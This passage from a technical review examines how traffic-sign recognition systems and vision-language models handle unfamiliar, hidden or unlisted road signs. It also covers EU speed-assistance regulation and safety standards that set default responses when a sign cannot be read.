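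A further rule makes a locked "unknown" easier to replace by letting two readings of any sign name override it. Mishra and colleagues justify this on the ground that "suppression of unknown is less safety-critical than suppression of real class changes". It is unclear when this rule would apply, because the other rules never lock "unknown". But the whole design similarly favours sign names over "unknown".

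The preference makes sense when "unknown" results from a bad view. If the system has locked in "stop" and a lorry then hides part of the sign, the next readings may be "unknown", but the car should still stop.

Suppressing "unknown" works badly when the first name was wrong. Suppose an unlisted "road closed" board looks like a direction sign from a distance. The system locks in that name after three readings of "direction" at 70% confidence. As the car gets closer, the classifier outputs "unknown" at 91% five times in a row. The memory now contains only "unknown", but the system still reports a direction sign, and the car may drive on towards the closure. If the system had instead mistaken an advertisement for a stop sign, the car might brake for no reason.

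A correct sign name can also fail to replace a wrong one. If the system wrongly locks "60" with a mean confidence of 89%, later readings of "80" must average more than 94% to replace it. No later reading could replace a name locked with a mean confidence of 95% or more, because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

A designer could let "unknown" release the lock when it comes from a larger and sharper view, but the system would then have to distinguish an unreadable sign from a clear one that isn't on its list. Lazar and colleagues provide some of that information, with separate outputs for how readable a sign is, how much of it is hidden and whether it applies to the car's road. A readable, relevant sign that the system can't name deserves more caution than a blurred one.

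### What happened on unfamiliar signs

Mishra and colleagues tested Edge-TSR on four videos. In the table, each sign in each frame counts as one instance, and accuracy is the share of instances that the system both located and labelled correctly.

| Video | Frames | Sign instances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense city traffic | 27,030 | 53,231 | 75.33% |
| Rain | 12,247 | 6,168 | 68.64% |
| Rural roads without street lighting | 7,042 | 1,127 | 62.10% |
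| Unfamiliar signs | 4,413 | 2,181 | 37.05% |

The classifier caused most of the drop on unfamiliar signs. Accuracy on these signs was about half of what it was in dense traffic, while the detector's mean average precision fell only from 73.12% to 59.44%. Mishra and colleagues found confident wrong labels on this video even though the classifier could label a sign "unknown".

In the example frames, the classifier correctly labelled one unlisted directional board "unknown" with 91% confidence. It labelled two others "direction" at 50% and 52%, which is too low to lock the label, but the system can still output it while the track has no locked name. The classifier mistook the blue board for a direction sign with 89% confidence, easily enough to lock the wrong label.

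The video mixes listed signs in unusual forms with signs outside the 41 classes, and Mishra and colleagues do not report separate results for the two, so the 37.05% is not a rejection rate. They also do not say how many unlisted signs the system labelled "unknown", so the test does not show how often the catch-all class worked.

The comparison with dense traffic may also exaggerate the effect of unfamiliar signs. The dataset's images came from the other three videos, so the classifier was probably trained on images of some of the same physical signs. The researchers recorded the unfamiliar signs separately.

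Rejection did work on at least one object that was not a sign. In the rain video, water on the lens blurred a brake light, and the detector mistook it for a sign. The classifier labelled it "unknown" at 83%.

### Steady labels and correct labels

Mishra and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of consecutive frames in which a tracked sign keeps the same label. They warn that a system can score 100% by always giving the same wrong label. Removing parts of Edge-TSR showed that consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

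| Version | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Voting without locking | 65.17% | 97.77% |
| Locking on the first confident reading | 62.64% | 98.76% |
| Voting and locking | 75.33% | 99.31% |

The version that locked in the first confident reading was steadier than voting alone but less accurate, because it also locked in momentary mistakes. Accuracy without any memory was 64.75%. Neither voting nor locking helped much alone, but together they added more than ten percentage points.

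This test used the dense-traffic video, in which most mistakes could be labels flickering randomly between listed signs. Voting filters out these flickers well, but it can't correct the label of a board that looks like a direction sign in every frame. The lock then keeps the wrong label even if later frames make it doubtful. Planning software that treats steady labels as reliable would give the wrong label more weight because of the lock.

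### From still images to video

Three other systems did much worse on video than on still images from the same recordings. Mean average precision fell from 90.00% to 60.50% for YOLO-LLTS, from 90.82% to 70.48% for YOLO-TS, and from 94.46% to 65.73% for LENS-Net. YOLO-TS was the best of the three on video, although LENS-Net had been the best on still images.

Part of this drop of 20 to 30 points comes from how Mishra and Lone chose the still images. They took one frame per second and discarded frames in which severe glare or blur hid every sign, but a car's camera does not filter out such frames. Rejection rates, which are high in single-image experiments, may therefore also be lower on video, although this comparison did not measure rejection.

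Mishra and colleagues then added Edge-TSR's tracking, voting and filtering to YOLO-TS. Edge-TSR relabels an advertisement as "unknown" if its box is less than 50 pixels wide or high. This rule changed the labels of 13.4% of the detector's boxes, and the tracker dropped another 7.4%. Precision averaged over the classes rose from 58.58% to 67.49%, but recall fell from 66.92% to 57.99% and accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%.

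The score counts those relabelled boxes as errors, but their effect on driving depends on what they contained, which Mishra and colleagues don't report. If a box really showed a small advertisement, a car that ignores both labels would behave as before. If it showed a distant stop sign that the classifier had mistaken for an advertisement, the "unknown" label would let the car respond with caution. But a car that brakes for "unknown" would now also brake for many small advertisements.

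They also tested Edge-TSR on a 55-minute drive along a 26 km route. It processed 16.18 frames per second and made 10,371 recognition decisions without a remote server. The trial shows that a small computer can keep up with live video, but the researchers give no accuracy for the drive. In a few high-speed frames, a sign disappeared before the system had enough readings. The results appeared on a dashboard screen, so the trial didn't test what a car should do after an "unknown" result.

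### How long commercial cars remember a sign

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Alongside their main study of attacks, they examined how long each car kept a sign in memory. They parked the car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been.

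| Car | Signs tested | Remembered after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No, and not after 20 seconds either |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes, both |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes |

Each car gave the same result in all three repeats of every test. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a sign for less than three seconds after the last detection. Three of the cars instead seemed to store the sign's position and cleared it only when they passed that point. The speed-limit display also showed a new limit only as the car passed the sign.

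This memory helps when a lorry hides a sign that the car has already read, but it can also preserve a false reading until the car reaches the sign. Wang and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one false reading as 1 − (1 − x)^m, where m is the number of stretches of road, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and x is the chance of a false reading in each stretch. If x is 20% and the car covers five stretches, the chance is 67%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the chance would be lower if they tended to occur together.

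The researchers used the formula for fake signs, but it applies equally to an unlisted sign that the car sometimes mistakes for a listed one. Rejecting the sign in one frame would help little if the car misidentified it in another and stored the result. But the experiment doesn't show that one misidentified frame is enough. A camera recording 20 frames per second captures 20 images of a sign shown for one second, and the car's software may use a vote across those images before storing anything.

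Wang and colleagues also did not test whether a later, different reading replaces the first. If the car keeps its first reading, it names the sign from the most distant and usually worst view, and a clear view near the sign cannot correct an early mistake. This matters even more for rejection, because a car might let one sign name replace another but still ignore "unknown", as Edge-TSR does. The tests did not include unlisted signs, and the cars drove at only 5 mph in a rooftop car park, so the results do not show how these cars handle a rejected sign on the road.

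### Signs that the detector misses

A catch-all class can't help if the detector misses the sign, because the classifier then has nothing to label. On Edge-TSR's video of unlit rural roads, detection got much worse, but the classifier remained fairly precise on the signs it received.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built an alarm that warns when a detector has missed a sign. On Belgian test pictures, their detector missed about 25% of signs in normal conditions, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. The detector reports an object only if the object's score is at least 0.5. Lowering that threshold finds more signs, but in rain and fog the detector would have to accept every candidate to match its normal miss rate.

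The alarm uses the detector's internal activity instead. A missed sign often still causes a strong response somewhere in the network, even if the final score is too low. The method works in four steps:

1. It finds areas of strong activity where the detector has not reported a sign.
2. It takes the highest value in each area from each of 4,640 channels, which respond to different visual patterns.
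3. It feeds these values to a second, smaller network.
4. That network decides whether the area contains a missed sign or something else.

At a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs, 89.9% of the alarms on the Belgian pictures were correct, falling to 76.5% in simulated fog. On German pictures, which neither network had seen in training, 90.8% were correct. A separate image classifier trained to find missed signs did much worse, with 49.0% of its alarms correct in normal conditions.

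Out of 100 signs in normal conditions, the detector would miss 25, and the alarm would catch at most 20 of them, with about two false alarms. In fog, the alarm would catch at most 48 of 60 missed signs, with about 15 false alarms, leaving at least 12 signs unnoticed. These are best-case figures, because a sign that causes no strong activity never reaches the second network.

An alarm shows where a sign may be, but not which sign it is. The vehicle therefore has to make much the same decision as after an "unknown" result, and ignoring the alarm is similarly dangerous. Rahman and colleagues suggest checking the area again and, if alarms become more frequent, asking a person to take over. They tested the alarm only on still pictures of three broad groups of signs. On video, the system could often check again in the next frames without stopping the car, but a false alarm caused by a fixed object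 could recur in every frame.

A second sensor can reduce the number of missed signs. Lazar and colleagues combine the camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The reflective coating on traffic signs returns a strong signal whatever the sign's design, so lidar can help find signs with unfamiliar designs. Their system missed 0.49% of signs across 221,068 driving sequences from Qualcomm's own data. The classifier therefore receives nearly every sign to name or reject, but lidar doesn't show what an unlisted sign means.

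## Experiments with broader sign categories and with models that read signs

A system that cannot identify the exact sign may still have enough information to recognise it as a speed limit or a warning. A single "other" label discards that information. Researchers have tested two ways of keeping it. A hierarchical classifier gives a broader category when the exact one is uncertain. A vision-language model, which learns from both pictures and text, can describe a sign in words and read text on signs that are not on any predefined list.

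### Falling back to a family of signs

A hierarchical classifier arranges its labels in a tree, where "50 km/h" belongs to "speed limit", which belongs to "prohibition", which belongs to "sign". The simplest version adds up an ordinary classifier's probabilities within each category. It then gives the most specific answer whose probability clears a threshold, which is 0.8 in this invented example.

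| Level | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sign | 50 km/h | 0.46 |
| Exact sign | 60 km/h | 0.37 |
| Exact sign | 80 km/h | 0.09 |
| Exact sign | No overtaking | 0.05 |
| Exact sign | Give way | 0.03 |
| Family | Speed limit (50, 60 or 80) | 0.92 |
| Wider family | Prohibition (speed limit or no overtaking) | 0.97 |
| Whole tree | Sign | 1.00 |

No single speed limit reaches the threshold of 0.8, but together they total 0.92, so the answer is "speed limit". With a threshold of 0.95 the answer would be "prohibition", and with 0.98 it would be "sign", which is no more useful than "other".

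A vehicle that receives only the label "speed limit" could stop accelerating, look for a nearby limit on its map and wait for a clearer view. It would have no reason to stop, though it might if the sign could be a stop sign. But without a number, it could not set its cruise control or tell whether the limit had gone up or down. If the classifier also passed on the probability of each limit, the vehicle could keep to 50, the lowest candidate, until later frames gave a clearer reading.

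The missing number can matter a great deal. Gao and colleagues rated confusions between German signs on three levels of severity. Within the speed-limit family, they gave reading a 20 sign as 50 the highest level and reading a 50 sign as 60 the middle one.

A family label is most useful when the signs it covers call for similar responses. Most warnings require the driver to slow down or pay attention, so "some warning" is often enough to act on. But "some prohibition" could mean no entry, which bars the car from the road, or no overtaking, which doesn't affect a car that isn't overtaking. Designers could group signs by the response they require, but the signs in each group might then look less alike, making the groups harder for a network to learn.

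Adding up the probabilities of the signs in a family works for a blurred sign but can fail for an unlisted one. Ruiz and Serrat (2022), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Traffic Sign Recognition*, give the example of a classifier that knows limits of 10, 20, 50, 90 and 120 and meets a 30 sign. If it gives "50" a probability of 0.9, that wrong answer passes the threshold, so the classifier does not fall back to the speed-limit family. If it splits the probability between 50 and 90, it gives the right family, but the lower of the two limits is still 20 km/h too high.

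*ProHOC* (2025) addresses this with a "none of these" option at every branch of the tree. Suppose an input has a 95% probability of being a prohibition. If it is a prohibition, it has a 90% probability of being a speed limit, and if it is a speed limit, a 70% probability of being none of the known ones. Multiplying the three gives a probability of about 60% that the input is an unknown speed limit. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) also aims to place each unknown input in the most suitable broad category. Neither method is specific to road signs.

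### How often unseen signs land in the right family

Ruiz and Serrat measured this on real signs. Their network turns each crop into a vector and compares it with a learned prototype vector for every known sign type and every family. The system answers with the sign type or family whose prototype is closest, and a family answer means a new kind of sign within that family. To teach the network what a family looks like, the researchers relabelled a random share of the training pictures with the family name, choosing different pictures in each round. An adjustable bonus for the family prototypes controls how readily the system answers with a family.

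The unseen signs were roughly the rarest fifth of sign types, 23 from the Tsinghua-Tencent dataset and 39 from Mapillary's, which were left out of training. With a larger bonus, the model places more unseen signs in the right family but gives fewer known signs their exact names.

| Known signs named correctly | Unseen signs in the right family, Tsinghua-Tencent | Unseen signs in the right family, Mapillary |
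|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 48% |
| 70% | 84% | 41% |
| 80% | 81% | 36% |
| 90% | 75% | 24% |

The Tsinghua-Tencent results are good enough to be useful, but the Mapillary results are poor. Mapillary's signs are far more varied than the Chinese signs in Tsinghua-Tencent, which are standard circles and triangles. Ruiz and Serrat also merged Mapillary signs that have the same meaning but look different, which made each class more varied. The Mapillary tree has 40 families and the Tsinghua-Tencent tree has 14, so there are more wrong families to choose from.

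In these percentages, an answer is correct only if it names the sign's immediate family. For an unseen turn restriction that belongs under "no turn", the answer "regulatory" is true but counts as an error. Ruiz and Serrat therefore also counted the steps through the tree from each answer to the right family. On Mapillary, with 80% of known signs named correctly, the average was 0.99 steps, which works out at about 1.5 steps per wrong answer.

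This distance does not measure danger. For the unseen 30 sign, the right family is "speed limit", and the answers "prohibition" and "50" are both one step away from it. "Prohibition" is vague but true, while "50" gives the car a false limit. A safety test would need to report separately how many unseen signs received an exact name.

The method did much better than two earlier ones on road signs but only about as well on animals and birds. Ruiz and Serrat suggest this is because prohibition signs share visible features, while a category such as "carnivore" has no typical appearance. All the test pictures showed signs from the datasets' named classes, so the experiment did not measure how often an advertisement would end up in a family such as "prohibition". Tsinghua-Tencent's three family-level "other" labels could help measure this, since they cover objects that only resemble signs.

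### Recognising a sign from its attributes

A system can also identify a sign missing from its training pictures by comparing it with a template or a description. *Zero-Shot Traffic Sign Recognition Based on Midlevel Feature Matching* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) matched signs using features from the middle layers of a network, so new categories needed no retraining.

Gan, Li and colleagues' later paper, *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), uses a large vision-language model to name signs. The system cuts the sign out of the road picture, and the model describes the surroundings and suggests ten possible names from a list. The model then chooses a name using all of this, along with descriptions it has already written of each template's shape, colour and composition, and of the differences between similar signs. Accuracy was 93% on German signs, 89% on Belgian, 97% on Chinese, and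 89% and 85% on signs from Sapporo and Yokohama in Japan.

The method needs no training photographs of the signs, so a developer can add a new type by supplying a template. But it still chooses from a list, and like an ordinary classifier, it has no entry for a new sign if the agency that designed it hasn't published a template.

LENS-Net, the night-time system by Mishra and Lone, uses attributes inside a classifier with a fixed list. Its detector adjusts the brightness, tone and sharpness of each image before looking for signs. The classifier relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to give a picture and its matching text similar vectors. It works in four steps:

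1. CLIP turns the crop into one vector and a set of written prompts into others.
2. An attention layer, which weights information by relevance, adds cues from the prompts to the picture's vector, such as whether the sign has numbers or arrows.
3. A separate branch estimates shape and colour as probabilities, for example 85% circle, 10% octagon and 5% other.
4. A second attention layer combines the two branches, and the final layers score the 41 classes.

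On still images, LENS-Net had the highest precision and recall of nine models when averaged across classes, at 85.1% and 79.3%. Its overall accuracy of 88.4% was slightly below the best, 89.7%, so its advantage was probably on rarer signs. After training only on daytime pictures, it correctly identified 83.7% of night-time signs in a test with eight classes, compared with about 72% for two other systems. Its detection score later fell sharply on video.

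LENS-Net can output "unknown", which is one of its 41 classes, but not a broader category such as "some round prohibition". A developer could derive such a category from the shape and colour estimates, but these would be a weak check on the sign's name because both come from the same CLIP vector. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's shape and colour rules lost nearly all their value when the networks shared most of their parts.

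### Vision-language models on fixed lists

Garg and Aich used their relabelled Mapillary Vistas pictures to compare vision-language models with DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels or captions. For DINOv2, they collected labelled signs from American and European datasets, converted them to vectors, and gave each test crop the label of the sign with the closest vector. They gave the vision-language models no example pictures and prompted them to think step by step and answer with one of the 11 categories, including "others".

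The researchers tested seven versions of two model families, InternVL-3 and Gemma-3. They gave each model either a crop of the sign, the crop after a program had outlined the object, or the full picture with a red box around the sign. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models, with their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Crop | Full picture with red box |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 48.4% | – |
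| InternVL-3, 9 billion | 46.8% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| InternVL-3, 14 billion | 40.8% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-101, an ordinary trained classifier | 31.0% | – |
| InternVL-3, 1 billion | 8.5% | 4.0% |

DINOv2 had reference pictures to compare with, but it beat the best vision-language model by only 1.6 percentage points and still got more than half of the signs wrong. All seven vision-language models did worse with the full picture than with the crop, probably because a sign takes up so little of a street scene. Garg and Aich give no separate accuracy for "others", so it is unclear how well any model rejected signs outside the ten named types. The models also had to choose a one-word answer from a list, so they could not report a sign's text, and the study does not test how well they read.

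*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer list of 454 categories, one of which is "Other". Without training on road signs, three vision-language models named only 7% to 18% of signs correctly. After training, the best result for each was between 95% and 97%, compared with 94% for the best ordinary classifier. Text seems to help most with rare signs. On categories with fewer than 40 test pictures, a trained CLIP reached 93%, compared with 88% for the best ordinary classifier.

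CLIP compares the picture with the text for each category and picks the closest match, so it was still a closed-set classifier in this test. A developer can add a category by writing a new line of text, but accuracy may depend heavily on the wording. When Zhao and colleagues trained CLIP on category names alone and then added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule at test time, its accuracy fell from 96% to 67%. Training with the same descriptions prevented the drop.

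The models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their low scores without training do not show what current models can do.

### Reading signs that combine several messages

A long list of sign types is least useful for large panels that combine arrows, lanes, symbols and text. *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) divides such panels into parts with four functions: direction, lane, notice and construction. A vision-language model fills in a form for each part, which might record the permitted turn for a lane or the written destination for a direction. The method can handle a new arrangement as long as the model can read the parts.

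In one example, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and two large open models misread a lane sign, with errors that included miscounting arrows and assigning a U-turn ban to the wrong lane. Wang, Lin and Zhao trained smaller models on 726 examples and report much better results. During training, a model gets a higher reward the fewer changes its output needs to match the correct answer.

The form also has fields for a blurred, hidden or cut-off sign, which could separate an unreadable sign from an unlisted one.

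### Speed

Zhao and colleagues measured speed on an RTX 5090 desktop graphics card. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, processed 434 pictures a second, and CLIP processed 294. The models that generate text answers were far slower: LLaVA processed eight a second and BLIP-2 four. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.7 metres while LLaVA processes one sign and 3.5 metres while BLIP-2 does. That delay would be acceptable for a sign that stays in view for two or three seconds, but not if the model had to process several signs in every frame.

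A small vehicle computer has far less capacity. The Jetson Orin Nano that Mishra and colleagues used takes about 20 milliseconds per sign with an ordinary classifier and has 8 GB of memory in total. LLaVA's seven billion parameters would take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, so the model would fit only in compressed form. Longer answers also take more time. Garg and Aich's vision-language models took three to four days to process 2,000 pictures, or two to three minutes per picture, while DINOv2 finished in hours.

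A system could save time by using a fast classifier to name most signs and sending only those it labels "other sign" to a slower vision-language model. If the classifier confidently misnamed an unlisted sign, that sign would never reach the second model.

Speed matters less for building maps. On a 1.4 km university route, Zhao and colleagues used CLIP to name 34 signs and LLaVA to write the rule for each, then stored both on a map. A person could check such a map before any car relied on it.

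### Invented readings and the option to decline

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4o reads partly covered signs. They used 30 British signs, with between 10% and 100% of the sign visible, and compared four ways of prompting the model. Each answer had to include a description and one of 25 sign categories. A second language model scored the description from 0 to 10, and a stricter check measured whether it matched the meaning of a human-written reference.

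When 30% or less of the sign was visible, few answers scored above 7. Of those that did, 54% to 63% failed the stricter check, compared with 22% when the whole sign was visible. An answer about a mostly hidden sign can therefore score well and still have the wrong meaning. The check also rejected some answers over their wording, so not every failure was an invented reading.

The model followed the required format in at least 99.5% of its answers, so it almost always named a category, even when most of the sign was covered. The experiment does not show how often the model would have declined to name one if the instructions had allowed "I cannot read this". Splitting the work among three specialised prompts lowered the average score from 4.9 to 3.4.

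Vision-language models also make many errors when they describe whole road scenes. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) reports at least one hallucination in 92% of LLaVA's responses, 77% of GPT-4o's and 71% of GPT-4.5-preview's. These figures don't measure how often the models invent sign readings, because the study covers traffic objects in general and its error categories include overlooked objects as well as invented ones.

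### Does reading remove the need for a catch-all class?

The argument for reading signs is strongest when they contain words. A model that reads "road closed" gets the meaning even if no list includes the sign, so it needs no new class when an agency writes its own wording. It could also report "advertisement" or "too blurred to read", where a catch-all class gives both the same label. If it did this reliably, few signs would be left for an "other" class.

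Even with a larger vocabulary, a model must decline to read a sign that is too hidden or blurred to identify. A fluent guess may be harder to catch than one with low softmax confidence. A test would have to count how often the model declines to read a clear sign and how often it gives a reading for an illegible one. Noe and colleagues measured neither, because they required a category for every sign.

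A car may also correctly read text that doesn't apply to it, such as the word "stop" on the back of a van. Even when the text does apply, the planning software has to turn it into an action such as changing speed, stopping or choosing another lane. If a sign reads "Ford closed when flooded" and the software has no rule for fords, the car needs a default action even though it has read the sign correctly.

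## What regulations, standards and products specify for unrecognised signs

When a car can't identify a sign, or has no rule for what the sign means, its software still needs a default action. EU law specifies a dashboard signal for speed assistance systems, but this covers only speed limits, and only some of the reasons a system might not know the limit. The main safety standards leave the choice to the manufacturer. Suppliers' documents describe the classifier's label but not what the car does with it.

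### The possible default actions

The options range from doing nothing to stopping the car, and each one is safe in some situations and dangerous in others.

| Default action | A situation where it is safe | A situation where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sign | The object is a sticker on a van | The sign closes the road ahead |
| Keep the last known limit | Mud hides a sign that only repeats the limit | The sign lowers the limit from 80 to 30 at roadworks |
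| Use the map | Snow covers a permanent sign that is on the map | The sign is temporary and the map is older |
| Show the driver nothing | The driver has read the sign | The driver missed the sign and relies on the display |
| Show the driver a warning | The driver can still see the sign | Warnings come so often that the driver no longer looks |
| Slow down | The road behind is clear | A lorry is close behind on a motorway |
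| Ask a remote operator | The car is waiting in front of an unfamiliar barrier | The car will pass the sign in two seconds |
| Hand control to the driver | The driver is alert and the sign is far away | The driver is asleep |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The road has a wide, empty hard shoulder | The car would stop on a level crossing |

A minimal risk condition is a stable, low-risk state, often a standstill, that an automated vehicle enters when it can't continue safely.

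There is often too little time to involve a person. If the classifier first gets a readable view of a sign at 60 metres, the car reaches the sign in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and in 1.7 seconds at 130 km/h, so a remote operator or a distracted driver could hardly take over in time. At 30 km/h the car would take 7.2 seconds, so slowing down early can make other actions possible.

Aslansefat and colleagues propose a sequence of default actions for SafeML II, their statistical monitor. If confidence is slightly below the threshold, the car collects more images or checks the reading against a map or with nearby vehicles. If confidence is far below it, the driver decides. For cars without a steering wheel, they suggest that someone in a control centre take over remotely. They acknowledge that a person may not have enough time to respond and that no published standard sets the thresholds. They tested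 the monitor only on stored pictures, so the actions remain a proposal.

### How EU law defines the speed limit a car must know

Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the speed limit and either warns when the car exceeds it or tries to hold its speed down. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes the system compulsory in new motor vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements and tests, which have applied since July 2022. A manufacturer can't get approval for a vehicle type without meeting these requirements.

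The system may use a camera, signals from roadside equipment, a digital map or a combination of these. The European Commission considers the most reliable option to be a camera combined with satellite positioning and a map. If the system depends on data such as maps, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the vehicle's first seven years.

The delegated regulation also has its own taxonomy, an annex that lists each member state's speed-limit signs and the limit the system should derive from each. Some of these signs imply a limit without showing a number, such as the Belgian sign for an urban area, which means 50 km/h for a car. The tests count only the signs in this annex, so a system can pass without being able to handle any others.

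### The accuracy test

The first test checks whether the system can recognise signs that its map doesn't contain, such as temporary limits at roadworks. The testers choose at least three different numerical signs and make sure their positions aren't in the car's map. The system must show the right limit no later than two seconds after the car passes each sign. A second test does the same for signs that imply a limit. The signs must be undamaged and uncovered, and the car must have a clear view of each for at least one second. Fog, heavy rain and snow are excluded if they affect visibility.

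The third test is a 400 km drive on public roads. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is a share of distance:

Accuracy = distance with the correct limit ÷ total distance counted × 100%

To pass, the system must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. It could therefore pass a 400 km drive with the wrong limit, or none, for up to 40 km.

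This formula scores an unknown limit the same as a wrong one. Suppose two systems show the correct limit for 364 km. On the other 36 km, one shows a wrong limit and the other indicates that the limit is unknown. Both score 91%. If a third system guesses on those 36 km and is right for half of them, it scores 95.5%, although it shows a wrong limit for 18 km. The pass mark therefore favours guessing over rejection, although the regulation also has a general requirement to avoid or minimise errors.

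The test also leaves out many of the situations in which a classifier would need to reject a sign:

- Something partly hides the sign, or the sign is twisted out of position.
- The sign is missing, or its position would leave a driver new to the road unsure whether it applies.
- The sign gives ambiguous or conflicting information, for example about lanes, vehicle types or times of day.
- The system reacts to a very lifelike object that isn't an applicable road sign, and the testing body agrees to omit the error.
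- The country introduced the sign, or changed the limit it implies, within the previous 12 months.

A manufacturer may ask to count the excluded stretches that its system gets right, while those it gets wrong stay excluded. For example, a system that is correct on 323 of the 360 km that count scores 89.7% and fails. If it was also correct on 30 of the 40 excluded kilometres and the testing body accepts them, its score rises to 353 out of 390, or 90.5%, and it passes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a system handles hidden or unusual signs, and it isn't an estimate of the error rate on everyday roads.

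### What the driver sees when there is no limit

The delegated regulation specifies a default action for some unread signs. If the system can't determine the speed limit because a sign is obstructed, misplaced, missing or ambiguous, it must show the driver a dedicated signal. It may also show an assumed limit, but only with a prominent question mark next to the number. The question mark lets the driver tell an assumed limit from one read from a sign, a distinction an ordinary closed-set classifier doesn't make.

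This signal must differ from the system failure warning. If dirt covers the camera, the car has to show the failure warning, because the problem lies with the car and will affect every sign. Temporary sun glare doesn't count as a failure.

The regulation doesn't require the signal for a clear, undamaged sign outside the catalogue. If a local authority puts up a speed restriction in its own wording and the classifier labels it "other", the car doesn't have to tell the driver, and the display may keep showing the old limit without a question mark. The requirement also doesn't cover an ordinary 50 sign that the classifier rejects because its confidence is too low. The system should have recognised that sign, and the road test counts the distance as an error.

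The car has to warn a speeding driver only if the limit is known. An assumed limit shown with a question mark doesn't require a warning. The speed-control version also works from a known limit, so without one it has no required speed to hold. By default, then, the law has the car inform the driver and otherwise leave the speed alone. This is reasonable when the driver is watching the road, but it doesn't protect a driver who has also missed the sign.

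After a restart, the system must keep the previous limit, or the signal that it has none, unless it can work out the limit when the car enters the road. Keeping the old limit is useful if someone parks briefly in a 30 zone, but less so if the limit changed while the car was parked.

### The driver's power to override

The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start. The driver can also exceed the limit while the system is on. In a car that actively limits speed, the driver must be able to override the control by pressing the accelerator harder, without having to press it all the way down. The control then stays suspended until, for example, the car slows to the limit or the limit drops. In an explanatory memorandum, the European Commission describes the driver as "always in full control of the driving speed".

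Overriding matters most when the system has misread a sign. Speed control may slow the car by up to 3 metres per second every second, and in cars and light vans it may use the brakes. If it mistook a motorway sign for a 30 km/h limit, it could slow the car from 130 to 30 km/h in about nine seconds unless the driver overrode it. Overriding helps much less when the system rejects a sign, because the car does nothing that would prompt the driver to react.

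Manufacturers have to report how much time or distance drivers travel with the system off and how often drivers override the limit. High figures might mean the system makes annoying errors. Manufacturers don't have to report how often the system failed to find a limit, so regulators can't use these reports to compare rejection rates.

The system may also switch itself off when an automated driving system controls the speed. The rule about the question mark was written for a driver who can check the road, so it doesn't determine what a driverless car should do. It also doesn't cover unread signs that set no speed limit, such as "no entry" or "road closed".

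### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Safety standards cover driverless cars and signs of every kind, but in much more general terms. ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor, but a classifier can misname an unlisted sign while every component works as designed. Aslansefat and colleagues also cite an assessment that about 40% of the standard's software safety methods don't apply to machine learning.

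ISO 21448 addresses this second kind of hazard under the term "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. An unlisted "road closed" sign that nobody considered would be an unknown hazardous situation. Developers have to search for such situations, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and keep watching for new ones after the vehicle goes on sale. For known cases, they may improve the function, restrict where the car can use it or warn the driver.

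ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the component's safety requirements, the choice of training data, testing, and monitoring in use. A developer of a sign classifier would have to consider whether the data covers the signs on the intended roads and what happens when the input is unlike that data. A catch-all class or a separate monitor could be part of the solution, but the developer would have to justify using it.

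UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, including driverless vehicles. It is built around a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence combined with a structured chain of arguments. The manufacturer must argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, including when it meets something its designers did not foresee, and collect evidence in service that could prove the argument wrong. A high score for detecting unknown signs wouldn't be enough, because the argument must also cover what the car does after detecting one.

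None of these three standards prescribes a fixed response to an unread sign. Their requirements mostly concern how a company finds and controls risks, so two manufacturers could follow the same standard and choose different default responses. The standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding, but a company that claims to conform to one must meet its requirements.

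Hodge and colleagues say that developers planning for monitor alerts should define the immediate action, assess the impact of the alert and decide how to correct the cause. For an unknown sign, the car might slow down and check its map, and the developers might later add the sign to the training data. The plan needs all of these steps because retraining doesn't help the car approaching the sign now.

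### The risk profile hosted by NIST

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023), which NIST hosts, applies that framework to sign recognition in vehicles that drive themselves at least part of the time. The profile comes from a thesis and is numbered version 0.0. It often uses words like "must", but it is guidance and not a NIST requirement.

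Carlton and Eshete score each risk by adding its likelihood, from 1 to 4, to its impact, from 1 to 3. The table shows the risks most relevant to unrecognised signs.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tree or other object hides the sign | 3 | 3 | 6 (critical) | Mitigate |
| The sign has fallen | 2 | 3 | 5 (high) | Mitigate |
| The system doesn't recognise a sign held by a road worker | 2 | 3 | 5 (high) | Mitigate |
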